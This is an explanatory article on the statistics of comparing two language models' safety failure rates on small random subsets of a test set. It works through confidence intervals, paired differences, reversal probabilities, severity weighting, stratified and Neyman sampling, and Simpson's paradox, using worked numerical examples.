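# Comparing two models' safety on a small random subset of a test set

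## What is compared when two models are tested on part of a safety test

A safety test for language models is a set of prompts or tasks and a rule for deciding whether each response is unsafe. Some prompts ask outright for something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. Others make the request using a trick meant to get past the model's training (a jailbreak). An evaluator sends the prompts to a model, labels each response safe or unsafe, and reports the share labeled unsafe. Developers, outside testers and customers use these shares to compare models and often to say which of two is safer.

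Evaluators sometimes run only part of a safety test. Suppose one evaluator runs all 1,000 prompts in a test and finds 21 unsafe responses from model A and 19 from model B. A second evaluator with less time picks 100 of the same prompts at random and finds one unsafe response from A and three from B. Model B looks safer on the whole test, but model A looks safer on the sample, even though both evaluators counted correctly.

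The full set is all 1,000 prompts. The random subset is 100 prompts drawn from the full set without replacement, with every prompt equally likely to be chosen.

### Why evaluators run only part of a test

The most obvious reason to compare models on only part of a safety test is cost. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) puts a full pass over modern safety suites at around 100,000 responses. The six tests in the study range from 100 to 11,435 prompts, and one response per prompt from every model included (29 to 82 models, depending on the test) comes to roughly 950,000 responses. A person or another model must also label open-ended responses, which adds to the cost.

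Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, cost far more to test per item. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. But a single pass of one frontier model through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829. Some testers also say they have days rather than weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

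Developers also want quick results while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" of the model that the company takes at various points during training. Running a 12,000-prompt test on twenty snapshots would require 240,000 responses, or 24,000 if the team used a tenth of the prompts.

Test makers may also keep prompts secret. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, warns that public prompts can end up in training data, by design or by accident, and that scores then reflect memorisation. One remedy is to publish a small part of the test and restrict access to the rest. For the AILuminate test, MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists a public demo set of 1,200 prompts, along with practice and official tests of 12,000 each. Google DeepMind (2026) has piloted another remedy, in which an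 outside evaluator runs hidden prompts on a model without either side seeing the other's material.

Drawing prompts at random is one way to shorten a test. Spagliardi and colleagues mostly use earlier models' responses to select the prompts that separate safe models from less safe ones. This can shorten a test a great deal, but it requires those earlier responses, and its errors don't follow the simple rules that apply to a random draw.

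### The terms, in small numbers

The failure rate is the share of prompts on which a model gives an unsafe response. On the full set it is 2.1% for A and 1.9% for B; on the subset it is 1% for A and 3% for B. The subset result is a reversal because A, which fails more often than B on the full set, fails less often on the subset. If each model had failed on two of the 100 prompts, the result would have been a tie. Ties are not unusual at these rates, since 100 prompts will contain about two failures for each model on average.

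That expectation comes from a base rate, the failure rate typical of a model or category of prompts before anyone draws a sample. If recent models tend to fail on 2% of plain harmful requests, the base rate for such requests is 2%, and an evaluator who plans to run 50 should expect one failure.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the value it estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a failure rate p measured on n prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n). If p = 2.1%, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points with n = 1,000 and 1.4 points with n = 100, where it is more than half the failure rate.

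A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed failure rate, which gives 1.2% to 3.0% for model A and 1.1% to 2.7% for model B. This formula is unreliable when there are few failures. For example, two failures in 100 prompts would give an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.2% to 7.0%.

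Those two intervals treat A and B as if they had been tested on separate sets of prompts. A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models on each shared prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same ten-point gap on a single exam is stronger evidence that the second pupil is better.

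To do this for A and B one more number is needed, the overlap between their failures. Say that both models fail on the same 10 prompts. Then A alone fails on 11 and B alone on 9, which makes 20 discordant prompts, prompts on which exactly one of the two models fails. The other 980 add nothing to the difference. If b prompts defeat only A and c defeat only B, the difference in failure rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

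√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here that comes to 0.45 points, compared with 0.63 if we ignore the pairing. Pairing lowers the figure because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

Results on small subsets are also unsteady because they contain few discordant prompts. A random tenth of the full set will contain, on average, two of the 20. The subset on which A failed once and B failed three times may, by chance, have included one prompt that both models fail and two that only B fails.

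### Two questions about the same pair of models

"Which model fails less?" can mean two things, and evaluators often slide from one to the other.

Comparing two models can mean asking which one fails less on these 1,000 prompts. Running every prompt once answers that for the responses obtained. B failed 19 times and A failed 21 times, so there is nothing left to estimate. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published question list, where only those specific questions matter. A safety equivalent might be a short list of exact requests that no model may ever fulfil.

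More often the evaluator wants to know which model fails less on prompts of this kind. Users will not type in those 1,000 prompts; they will type in others. Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of similar questions, which makes the full set a sample too. For AILuminate this is close to literally true, because MLCommons had suppliers write more than twice the prompts it needed and then split them into a public and a hidden test. (NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes the two targets as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".)

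In most cases, the super-population is assumed for convenience and does not really exist. People who write test prompts do not draw them at random from everything a user might ask, and attackers change their methods once a defence works. A standard error computed on this assumption accounts only for random sampling variation, so it is better read as a lower bound on the total uncertainty.

Even on that generous reading, 21 failures against 19 give almost no evidence about which model is safer on prompts of this kind. The difference is 0.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.1 points. If each of the 20 discordant prompts were equally likely to defeat either model, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 9 would occur 82% of the time. If A were in fact worse by the observed amount, it would still fail less often than B in about 29% of fresh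 sets of 1,000 similar prompts, and tie in another 8%.

No amount of overlap between the two models' failures would make the ranking reliable. In the case most favourable to the ranking, all 19 of B's failures are among A's 21, which leaves two discordant prompts, and A fails both. If the models were equally safe, both prompts would go against the same model half the time, just as two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time. Wang makes a similar point with scores of 50 and 52 correct answers out of 100. When a model has an even chance of answering each drawn question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of five questions, so a gap of two is ordinary.

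So when the random subset ranks A as safer than B, it is wrong about the full set, but the full set itself gives little evidence about which model is safer. If the full set instead had 40 failures for A and 19 for B, again with 10 in common, the gap would be 2.1 points with a standard error of 0.62. A subset that reversed that order would very probably be wrong about both the full set and the models.

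The arithmetic of the two questions also differs. In survey sampling, as *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) sets out, the population is fixed and the only chance involved is in which members the surveyor picks. The variance of an estimate then carries a factor of (1 − n/N), the finite-population correction, where n is the size of the subset and N that of the full set. The factor reaches zero when n equals N. For an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the full set, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the total error into a part that comes from seeing only a subset and a part that comes from the full set being a sample in its own right. For the difference between A and B, with 20 discordant prompts in 1,000, the standard errors are:

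| Prompts run | Target: the difference on these 1,000 prompts | Target: the difference on prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 points | 1.41 points |
| 500 | 0.45 points | 0.63 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.45 points |

At 100 prompts the two columns hardly differ, so an evaluator can be vague about the target. At 1,000 prompts the 0.2-point gap is exact for one target and less than half its standard error for the other, so the choice of target determines how to interpret the gap.

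Gaps this small are common in published results. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in the Anthropic Red Team set. Each of those 67 models therefore failed on between 0 and 49 prompts. Since there are only 50 possible failure counts, some of these models must tie on the full set, and models next to each other in the ranking differ by less than one failure on average.

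Anthropic's card includes a similar comparison. On single harmful requests in seven languages, without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time (± 0.21) and Claude Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time (± 0.20). The gap of 0.15 points is smaller than the combined margin of 0.29, which treats the two margins as independent, though a paired margin could be narrower. Anthropic describes its models of this class as one model released in two forms with different safeguards, so one would expect similar rates. The table still marks the highest rate in bold and underlines the second-highest.

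### What can change besides the prompts

So far, only the choice of prompts has been random. Wang calls the resulting variation data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which arises because a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Prediction noise remains even when an evaluator runs the full set. Suppose model A responds unsafely half the time to each of 40 of the 1,000 prompts, and always responds safely to the rest. One pass over the full set will find about 20 failures, with a standard deviation of about three, so two passes could easily give 21 and then 18. A finding that B fails less often than A on the full set therefore describes one batch of responses, and might not hold for a second.

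Wang examined only tests of whether answers are correct, such as mathematics and coding tests, and found that prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise. He leaves open whether this holds for other kinds of test. The result could well be different for safety tests on which most models almost never fail.

The label is the remaining source of variation. A judge decides whether each response is unsafe, and in large tests the judge is usually another language model following written instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of those instructions on the same responses from six models to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks, but those in between changed order depending on the wording.

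## How often a random subset reverses the order of two failure rates

Suppose an evaluator has run models A and B on all 1,000 prompts and labelled every response. Only the choice of prompts for the subset is then random, so the evaluator can calculate exactly how often a subset reverses the order of the two failure rates.

In the example for this section, A fails on 40 prompts and B on 20, and both fail on the same 10.

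| | B fails | B responds safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| A responds safely | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

On the full set, A's failure rate is 4% and B's is 2%. Only the 40 discordant prompts, where exactly one model fails, can affect the order. A fails on 30 of them and B on 10.

If a subset contains x of A's 30 prompts and y of B's 10, A has x − y more failures than B in that subset. The order is correct if x > y and reversed if x < y, and the models tie if x = y. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) also counts ties separately from reversals.

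### A subset of 50 prompts

A subset of 50 is a twentieth of the full set, so on average it contains 1.5 of the prompts that only A fails and 0.5 of the prompts that only B fails. Counts of rare items in a random draw roughly follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing exactly x items when the average is μ as e^(−μ)μ^x/x!. For the two averages here:

| Prompts in the subset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
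|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A fails (average 1.5) | 22.3% | 33.5% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Only B fails (average 0.5) | 60.7% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The approximation also treats the two counts as independent. The probability of a tie is then 0.223 × 0.607 (no prompts of either kind) plus 0.335 × 0.303 (one of each) plus 0.251 × 0.076 (two of each) and so on, which adds up to about 26%.

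The order reverses when B has more of these prompts than A. The chance that A has none and B has at least one is 0.223 × 0.393, or 8.8%. A has one and B has at least two in another 3.0% of subsets, and the remaining cases add 0.4%. In total, the order is reversed in about 12% of subsets and correct in about 62%.

The exact calculation counts subsets. Write C(m, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from m, k for the size of the subset and N for the size of the full set. The probability of drawing exactly x and y discordant prompts is

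C(30, x) × C(10, y) × C(960, k − x − y) / C(1000, k).

This is a hypergeometric probability, which applies to draws without replacement. For a subset of 50, summing it over all pairs with x > y, x = y and x < y gives 62.8%, 25.3% and 11.9%, so the approximation was off by less than one percentage point.

In more than half of the reversals, the subset contains only one discordant prompt, which B fails. This occurs in 6.8% of all subsets of 50. A typical reversal is therefore a report of "no failures for A, one for B".

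### Larger subsets and the finite-population correction

The same calculation for larger subsets gives:

| Subset size | Correct order | Tie | Reversal | Reversal, Poisson approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.8% | 25.3% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 78.8% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 200 | 92.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Doubling the subset from 50 to 100 prompts halves the tie rate but cuts the reversal rate by less than a third. The reversal rate peaks at about 12% for subsets of around 40 prompts. It is lower for smaller subsets because most very small ones contain no discordant prompts (prompts that exactly one model fails), so the models tie. A subset of 10 prompts reverses the order 7% of the time, produces a tie 68% of the time and gives the correct order 24% of the time. A low reversal rate therefore indicates a good test only if the tie rate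 is also low.

For a subset of 500 prompts, the Poisson approximation gives a reversal rate more than twenty times too high because it leaves out the fraction of the full test set that the subset contains. The variance of the paired difference includes this fraction.

Give each prompt a score of +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. The average score over the full set is the difference in failure rates, (b − c)/N, where b and c are the numbers of prompts that only A and only B fail. Every squared score is 1 for a discordant prompt and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the scores is

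σ² = (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)².

Here that is 0.04 − 0.0004 = 0.0396. If the evaluator put each prompt back before drawing the next, the k draws would be independent and the variance of the subset's average would be σ²/k.

When prompts are drawn without replacement, drawing one that only A fails makes the next slightly less likely to be of that kind, so any two draws have a small negative covariance. Its size follows from the case where the subset is the full set, because the total score is then fixed and has zero variance. That variance is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) equal covariances, so each covariance must be −σ²/(N − 1).

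For a subset of k prompts, the variance of the total is kσ² − k(k − 1)σ²/(N − 1), which simplifies to kσ²(N − k)/(N − 1). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1).

The second factor, the finite-population correction, is 0.95 for a subset of 50 and 0.50 for a subset of 500. (The earlier version, 1 − n/N, applies when the variance is computed with N − 1 in the denominator, and gives the same result.) The true gap is 2 percentage points, and the standard errors for the four subset sizes are 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.6 points. Without the correction, the standard error at 500 prompts would be 0.9 points.

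In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the same correction to predict how far scores on random subsets of 70 text, image and agent benchmarks stray from full-set scores. They find that most subsets give small errors but a few give much larger ones, so a single subset that happens to match the full-set score is weak evidence that the method works. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) provides a cruder guarantee that doesn't require knowing which questions a model fails. For MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the score on 5,000 random questions (35.6% of the total) is within 1.54 points of the full-set score with 95% confidence. All six models in the study had smaller errors than the guarantee allowed.

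Counting the omitted prompts also shows why reversals disappear as the subset grows. On the full set, A has 20 more failures than B. For B to have more failures in the subset, the omitted prompts must contain at least 21 more failures for A than for B. That can't happen if only 20 prompts are omitted, so a reversal is impossible once the subset reaches 980 prompts. Long before that, a reversal requires nearly all of A's extra failures to be among the omitted prompts.

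### How shared failures help

Every additional shared failure removes one discordant prompt from each side. Keeping the totals at 40 and 20 and changing only the overlap gives these results for a subset of 50:

| Failures in common | Discordant prompts (A, B) | Correct order | Tie | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 20 | 61.1% | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 30, 10 | 62.8% | 25.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 20, 0 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0% |

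In the last row, A fails on everything that B fails on, so no subset can show B as worse. With a small subset, this overlap turns most of the reversals into ties and makes the correct order only slightly more common.

Miller expresses the benefit of pairing in terms of the correlation between the two models' scores. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, minus twice the product of the two standard errors and the correlation. In the main example, the correlation is 0.34 and the paired standard error is 83% of the unpaired one. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses 100 shared questions to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and reports paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

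How much two models' failures overlap has to be measured. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between models' results on 500 calculation problems. If failures on a safety test were as strongly correlated, A and B would share between 11 and 19 failures instead of 10. But calculation errors may be a poor guide to unsafe responses, and the failures of two models with different safety training could easily overlap less.

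Ling and colleagues treat this correlation as a problem because a subset of unusually easy prompts improves every model's score at once, so testing more models doesn't average the error away. But the same correlation helps when comparing two models.

These results depend on testing both models on the same subset. If each model got its own random 50 prompts, the shared failures would no longer cancel, and the reversal rate in the main example would rise from 11.9% to 17.5%.

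### Why the correct order is always likelier than the reverse

In every row of these tables, the correct order is more common than the reversed one. The same is true whenever one model has more failures on the full set and both models are compared on the same random subset, whatever its size. Pairing up subsets is enough to prove this.

1. Match each of the 10 prompts that only B fails with a different prompt that only A fails. This leaves 20 of A's prompts unmatched.
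2. Take any subset and make a mirror image of it. Wherever the subset contains one prompt of a matched pair and not the other, swap them. Leave everything else alone.
3. The mirror image has the same number of prompts, so a random draw is just as likely to produce it. Mirroring it again returns the original subset, so no two subsets share a mirror image.
4. Let m be A's failures minus B's failures within the matched pairs in the subset, and let u be the number of unmatched prompts in it. A's margin is m + u in the subset and −m + u in its mirror image.
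5. If the subset is a reversal, m + u is below zero. Since u can't be negative, m must be negative, and so −m + u is above zero. The mirror image has the correct order.

Each subset that reverses the order therefore has its own partner with the correct order, so the correct order is at least as likely as the reverse. It is strictly more likely because some subsets with the correct order have no reversed partner. For example, if a subset contains an unmatched prompt and is evenly split within the matched pairs, both it and its mirror image have the correct order.

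The result holds whether or not the prompts fall into groups with different failure rates, as long as every subset of the chosen size is equally likely. It is weak, though, because it doesn't cover how often ties occur and allows the probabilities of the correct and reversed orders to be almost equal. For the closer pair of models in the previous section, with 21 and 19 failures and 10 in common, a subset of 50 gives the correct order about 30% of the time, the reverse about 23% and a tie about 46%.

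### Severity weights

The proof requires every failure to count the same. Safety evaluators often have good reason to count them differently, since unsafe responses range from rude replies to working instructions for a weapon. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores each harmful answer on four components worth up to 25 points each. It then calculates expected harm by averaging the scores over all queries, with refusals scored as zero.

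Suppose A fails mildly on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and each failure has a weight of 1. B fails severely on 5 other prompts, and each failure has a weight of 100. A's mean harm is 100/1,000 = 0.1 and B's is 500/1,000 = 0.5. On this measure B is five times as harmful, even though its failure rate is one-twentieth of A's.

The probability that a random subset of 50 misses all five severe prompts is

(950 × 949 × 948 × 947 × 946) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) = 77.3%.

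In nearly all of those subsets, A has at least one mild failure, so B appears less harmful. The order of mean harm is therefore reversed in about 77% of subsets. It is correct in the 22.7% that contain a severe prompt, because the harm from one severe prompt exceeds the most A could accumulate over 50 prompts.

The mirror-image argument fails here because swapping a mild prompt for a severe one no longer swaps equal amounts. B's figure still averages exactly 0.5 over all possible subsets, so the estimate is unbiased. But no subset of 50 gives a figure near 0.5. About 77% give zero, and about 20% contain one severe prompt and give 2.0, four times the true value.

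B is worse on the full set whenever a severe failure has a weight above 20, and for any such weight a subset of 50 is wrong about 77% of the time. The error rate is this high because the full set has only five severe prompts. A subset of 200 contains none of them 33% of the time, and a subset of 500 contains none 3% of the time, which is about a hundred times the reversal rate for simple counts of 40 and 20.

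*SHARP* (2026) found a related pattern in social harms such as bias, where models with similar average risk differed widely in their worst cases. Its main measure is the mean over the worst 5% of cases, which would be two or three prompts in a subset of 50. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that severe behaviour can be too rare to measure by direct sampling, and instead collects examples at progressively higher thresholds of severity. An evaluator who can identify the severe prompts beforehand can more simply run all of them and sample only from the rest.

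### What a reader can infer from one subset

A reader usually sees one subset result and doesn't know the full-set counts used in these calculations. Suppose A failed once more than B on 50 random prompts. The reader can't tell from this result whether the full set is like the example with 40 and 20 failures, where 84% of untied subsets have the correct order, or the one with 21 and 19, where only about 56% do.

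How strongly a subset result favors one model depends on how large a gap the reader thought plausible before seeing it. Suppose the subset contains one discordant prompt, meaning one that only one model fails, and that model is A. This result is three times as probable if the discordant prompts in the full set split 30 to 10 against A as it is if they split 30 to 10 against B. If the possible splits are 11 to 9 against A and 11 to 9 against B, the result is only about 1.2 times as probable under the first as under the second.

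Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend choosing a plausible true difference from outside information, such as earlier tests of similar models, and calculating how often a study of this size would get the sign wrong. They apply this to a survey that claimed attractive parents have more daughters. If the true difference were 0.1 percentage points and the standard error 3.3, a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign 46% of the time, and a non-significant one 49%. The survey's observed difference of 8 points can't serve as the assumed true difference, because the differences reported from noisy studies tend to be large.

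*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later critique, argues that such wrong-sign calculations have limited use and that researchers do better to test against the smallest difference that would matter. For a subset of 50, both approaches lead to much the same conclusion. A two-sided exact test at the usual 5% level can't detect any difference between the models unless the subset contains at least six discordant prompts, and only 1.2% of subsets in the main example contain that many.

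A tie is no evidence that the models are equally safe, since a quarter of the subsets in the main example are tied even though A fails twice as often as B. Finding no severe failures is somewhat more informative, because it limits how many there could be. If B has no severe failures in a random 50 of 1,000 prompts, the reader can reject, at the 5% level, a total of 57 or more in the full set, but not a total of 56.

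## Prompt groups with different failure rates

The calculations so far depended only on how many prompts each model fails, not on what kind they are. But safety tests usually mix several kinds of prompts, and a model may do well on one kind and badly on another. A random subset can then, by chance, include too many prompts of a kind that favours one model.

Suppose the full set has 900 plain harmful requests and 100 jailbreaks, with these results:

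| Prompt group | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 900 plain requests | 9 (1%) | 27 (3%) |
| 100 jailbreaks | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 49 (4.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |

B is safer on the full set, although A is safer on the group that makes up nine-tenths of it.

### The mix at which the order flips

Let w be the share of jailbreaks in a subset. A's expected failure rate is 0.01(1 − w) + 0.40w, or 0.01 + 0.39w. B's is 0.03(1 − w) + 0.10w, or 0.03 + 0.07w. The two rates are equal when 0.32w = 0.02, or w = 6.25%. A is expected to fail less often than B only when the share of jailbreaks is below 6.25%. The share in the full set is 10%, which is not far above that threshold.

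In a subset of 50, 6.25% is 3.1 prompts, so any subset with three or fewer jailbreaks favours A. Of random subsets, 0.4% have no jailbreaks, 2.6% have one, 7.5% have two and 13.8% have three, for a total of 24.3%.

This differs from the reversal rate, because in a subset with three jailbreaks and 47 plain requests, the expected number of failures is 1.67 for A and 1.71 for B, so either model could easily fail more often. A subset with the full set's exact mix can also reverse the order if it happens to miss the jailbreaks that A fails on. The reversal rate can be calculated by assuming that both models fail on four of the same jailbreaks and none of the same plain requests, which is about the overlap expected if they failed independently within each group. Then only A fails on 45 prompts and only B fails on 33. For a subset of 50, the hypergeometric calculation gives the correct order 52%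 of the time, a tie 20% and a reversal 28%.

In tests of ability, the ranking of models often changes from one group of prompts to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) sorted the questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill and tested 15 open-weight models. It found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, found a prompt category in which three Claude models were in the top five, although no Claude model was in the top 20 overall. Neither result is about unsafe responses, and rankings by safety may change more or less often between groups.

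### How much of the noise comes from the mix

The variance of the paired difference has two parts. One comes from chance in how many prompts of each group the subset contains, and the other from chance in which prompts of each group it contains. Keep the +1, −1 and 0 scores from the previous section. If group g makes up a share W of the full set and its scores have mean d and variance v, then

total variance = sum of W × v (within groups) + sum of W × (d − overall mean)² (between groups).

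The mean score is −0.02 for plain requests, +0.30 for jailbreaks and +0.012 overall. The between-group variance is therefore 0.9 × (−0.032)² + 0.1 × (0.288)² = 0.0092.

The within-group part depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If they fail independently within each group, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances:

- plain requests: 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.039
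- jailbreaks: 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.33

The average within-group variance, weighted by group size, is 0.9 × 0.039 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.0681. The total variance is 0.0773, so about 12% of it is between groups.

The mix of jailbreaks and plain requests affects the comparison less than the random choice of prompts within each group. Swapping one plain request for a jailbreak raises A's expected margin over B by 0.32 failures. The number of jailbreaks in a random 50 prompts has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the mix typically moves the margin by 0.7 failures. The random choice of prompts within each group typically moves it by 1.8, and the expected margin is only 0.6.

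The mix of plain requests and jailbreaks would matter more if the models' failures overlapped more. The overlap is largest when B fails on every plain request that A fails on, and A fails on every jailbreak that B fails on. Even then, the between-group part is only 19% of the total.

The effect of the mix on a comparison depends on how much the gap between the models varies from group to group. Looking at only one model can overstate that effect. For A alone, the difference between groups accounts for 29% of the variance, because A fails much more often on jailbreaks. But if both models failed 30 points more often on jailbreaks than on plain requests, the mix would strongly affect each model's score without changing the expected difference.

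### Fixing the number of prompts from each group

An evaluator who knows which group each prompt belongs to can remove the between-group part of the variance by stratified sampling, which means deciding beforehand how many prompts to take from each group and drawing that number at random within it. Proportional allocation gives each group the same share of the subset as it has of the full set, here 45 plain requests and five jailbreaks. This cuts the variance by the same 12%, so a stratified subset of 50 is about as precise as a simple random subset of 57.

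Most of the noise remains because five jailbreaks are still very few. A fails on two of them on average, but it fails on none in 7% of draws and on four or five in 8%. On the 45 plain requests, A averages 0.45 failures and B averages 1.35, but a draw can easily produce more failures for A than for B.

The evaluator can do better by taking more prompts from the group where results vary most. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the standard rule, Neyman allocation, which makes the number of prompts from each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) credits the rule to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

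In the example, the standard deviations are √0.039 = 0.197 for plain requests and √0.33 = 0.574 for jailbreaks. Multiplying each by its group's size gives 178 and 57, so jailbreaks should get 57/235 of the subset, or about 12 prompts out of 50, and plain requests the other 38.

That subset has more than twice the full set's share of jailbreaks, so the evaluator can't simply count failures. A would be expected to fail on 10.4% of it and B on 4.7%, a gap nearly five times the true one. Reweighting corrects this. The evaluator calculates the difference between the models within each group, then combines the two using the full set's shares:

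estimated difference = 0.9 × (difference on plain requests) + 0.1 × (difference on jailbreaks).

Averaged over all possible draws, this gives exactly 1.2 points. The variance is (0.9 × 0.197 + 0.1 × 0.574)² / 50, about 28% lower than for a simple random subset. It is the precision of about 70 random prompts for the cost of 50. (The finite-population correction changes the 12% and 28% by less than a point each.)

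The effect on the order of the models is less straightforward:

| How the 50 prompts are chosen | Standard error | Correct order | Tie | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 3.8 points | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| 45 plain, 5 jailbreaks | 3.6 points | 53% | 20% | 26% |
| 38 plain, 12 jailbreaks, reweighted | 3.2 points | 68% | 1% | 31% |

Neyman allocation gives the correct order far more often, but it also gives more reversals. Ties almost disappear because a failure on a plain request now moves the estimate by 2.4 points and one on a jailbreak by 0.8, so they rarely cancel exactly. The correct order appears in 65%, 67% and 69% of untied subsets for the three methods. Better sampling helps, but 50 prompts are still too few to find a gap of 1.2 points.

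Gains of similar size occur in practice. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated one model's accuracy on 3,000 general-knowledge questions. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's ten answers to each question disagreed. Averaged over five sample sizes from 50 to 800, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the squared error of simple random sampling. Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations, which a real evaluator would not have, had 82.8%. Estimating them from the smaller model's answers gave 83.7%. These figures are for a single model's score, and pairing two models could change them in either direction.

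*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports two applications in which stratifying cut the variance by 21% and 22%. Neyman allocation added little further reduction, even with perfect information, and the paper recommends proportional allocation as the default. In this example, Neyman allocation provides more than half of the gain because jailbreak scores vary nearly three times as much as plain-request scores. Evaluators can expect such contrasts when one group almost never produces failures.

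The evaluator needs the standard deviations before running the test, but a small pilot estimates them poorly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result that allocations based on a small pilot can be less efficient than giving each group the same number of prompts. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because a small pilot may contain no failures. In a pilot of ten plain requests, there is about a two-thirds chance that neither model fails. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule assigns no further prompts to plain requests, which make up 90% of the test.

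Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to every group's estimated standard deviation, which moves the allocation closer to proportional. *TS-Neyman* instead updates the allocation as results come in and keeps sampling groups whose variance is still uncertain. An evaluator can also base the allocation on earlier models' failure rates, as long as the new models fail in roughly the same groups.

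### When the two models get different prompts

Everything so far assumes that both models run on the same subset. If they run on different subsets, a difference in the mix of prompt groups can make the safer model look worse, even when it is safer in every group.

Take a new pair of models, where A is safer than B on both plain requests and jailbreaks:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on plain requests | 1% | 2% |
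| Failure rate on jailbreaks | 20% | 25% |
| Prompts run | 30 plain, 20 jailbreaks | 45 plain, 5 jailbreaks |
| Expected failures | 0.3 + 4.0 = 4.3 | 0.9 + 1.25 = 2.15 |
| Expected failure rate | 8.6% | 4.3% |

A's expected failure rate is twice B's, although A is less likely to fail on either kind of prompt. On the full set of 900 plain requests and 100 jailbreaks, A would fail 29 times and B 43.

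This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951). Udny Yule had described a closely related effect in 1903. The earlier example, with 49 failures against 37, is not Simpson's paradox, because each model was safer in one group.

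The paradox can occur only when the two models are tested on different mixes of prompts. If both run on the same prompts, A's expected failure rate is lower whatever the share of jailbreaks. A can still have the higher observed rate by chance, depending on which prompts are drawn.

Extreme mismatches are very unlikely with separate random subsets. The chance that a random 50 prompts from this full set include 20 or more jailbreaks is less than one in 100 million. But milder mismatches can also flip the expected order. If B's subset has two jailbreaks, six in A's are enough. The mix alone flips the expected order about 12% of the time with separate random subsets of 50 prompts, and less than 1% of the time with subsets of 200.

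A convenience sample, made up of whatever prompts are at hand, has no such protection. Testers may give a new model the hardest jailbreaks because it has already passed the easy ones. A developer may report results on its own prompts, and users may take difficult requests to the model they think is most capable. Collecting more prompts in the same way doesn't reduce the mismatch.

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) measured how much more a selected sample can distort a score than a random one. They recorded the scores of 125 models, all now old, on tenths of a reading-comprehension test. A model's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across random tenths, and 12.5 points when they sorted the questions by difficulty before dividing them.

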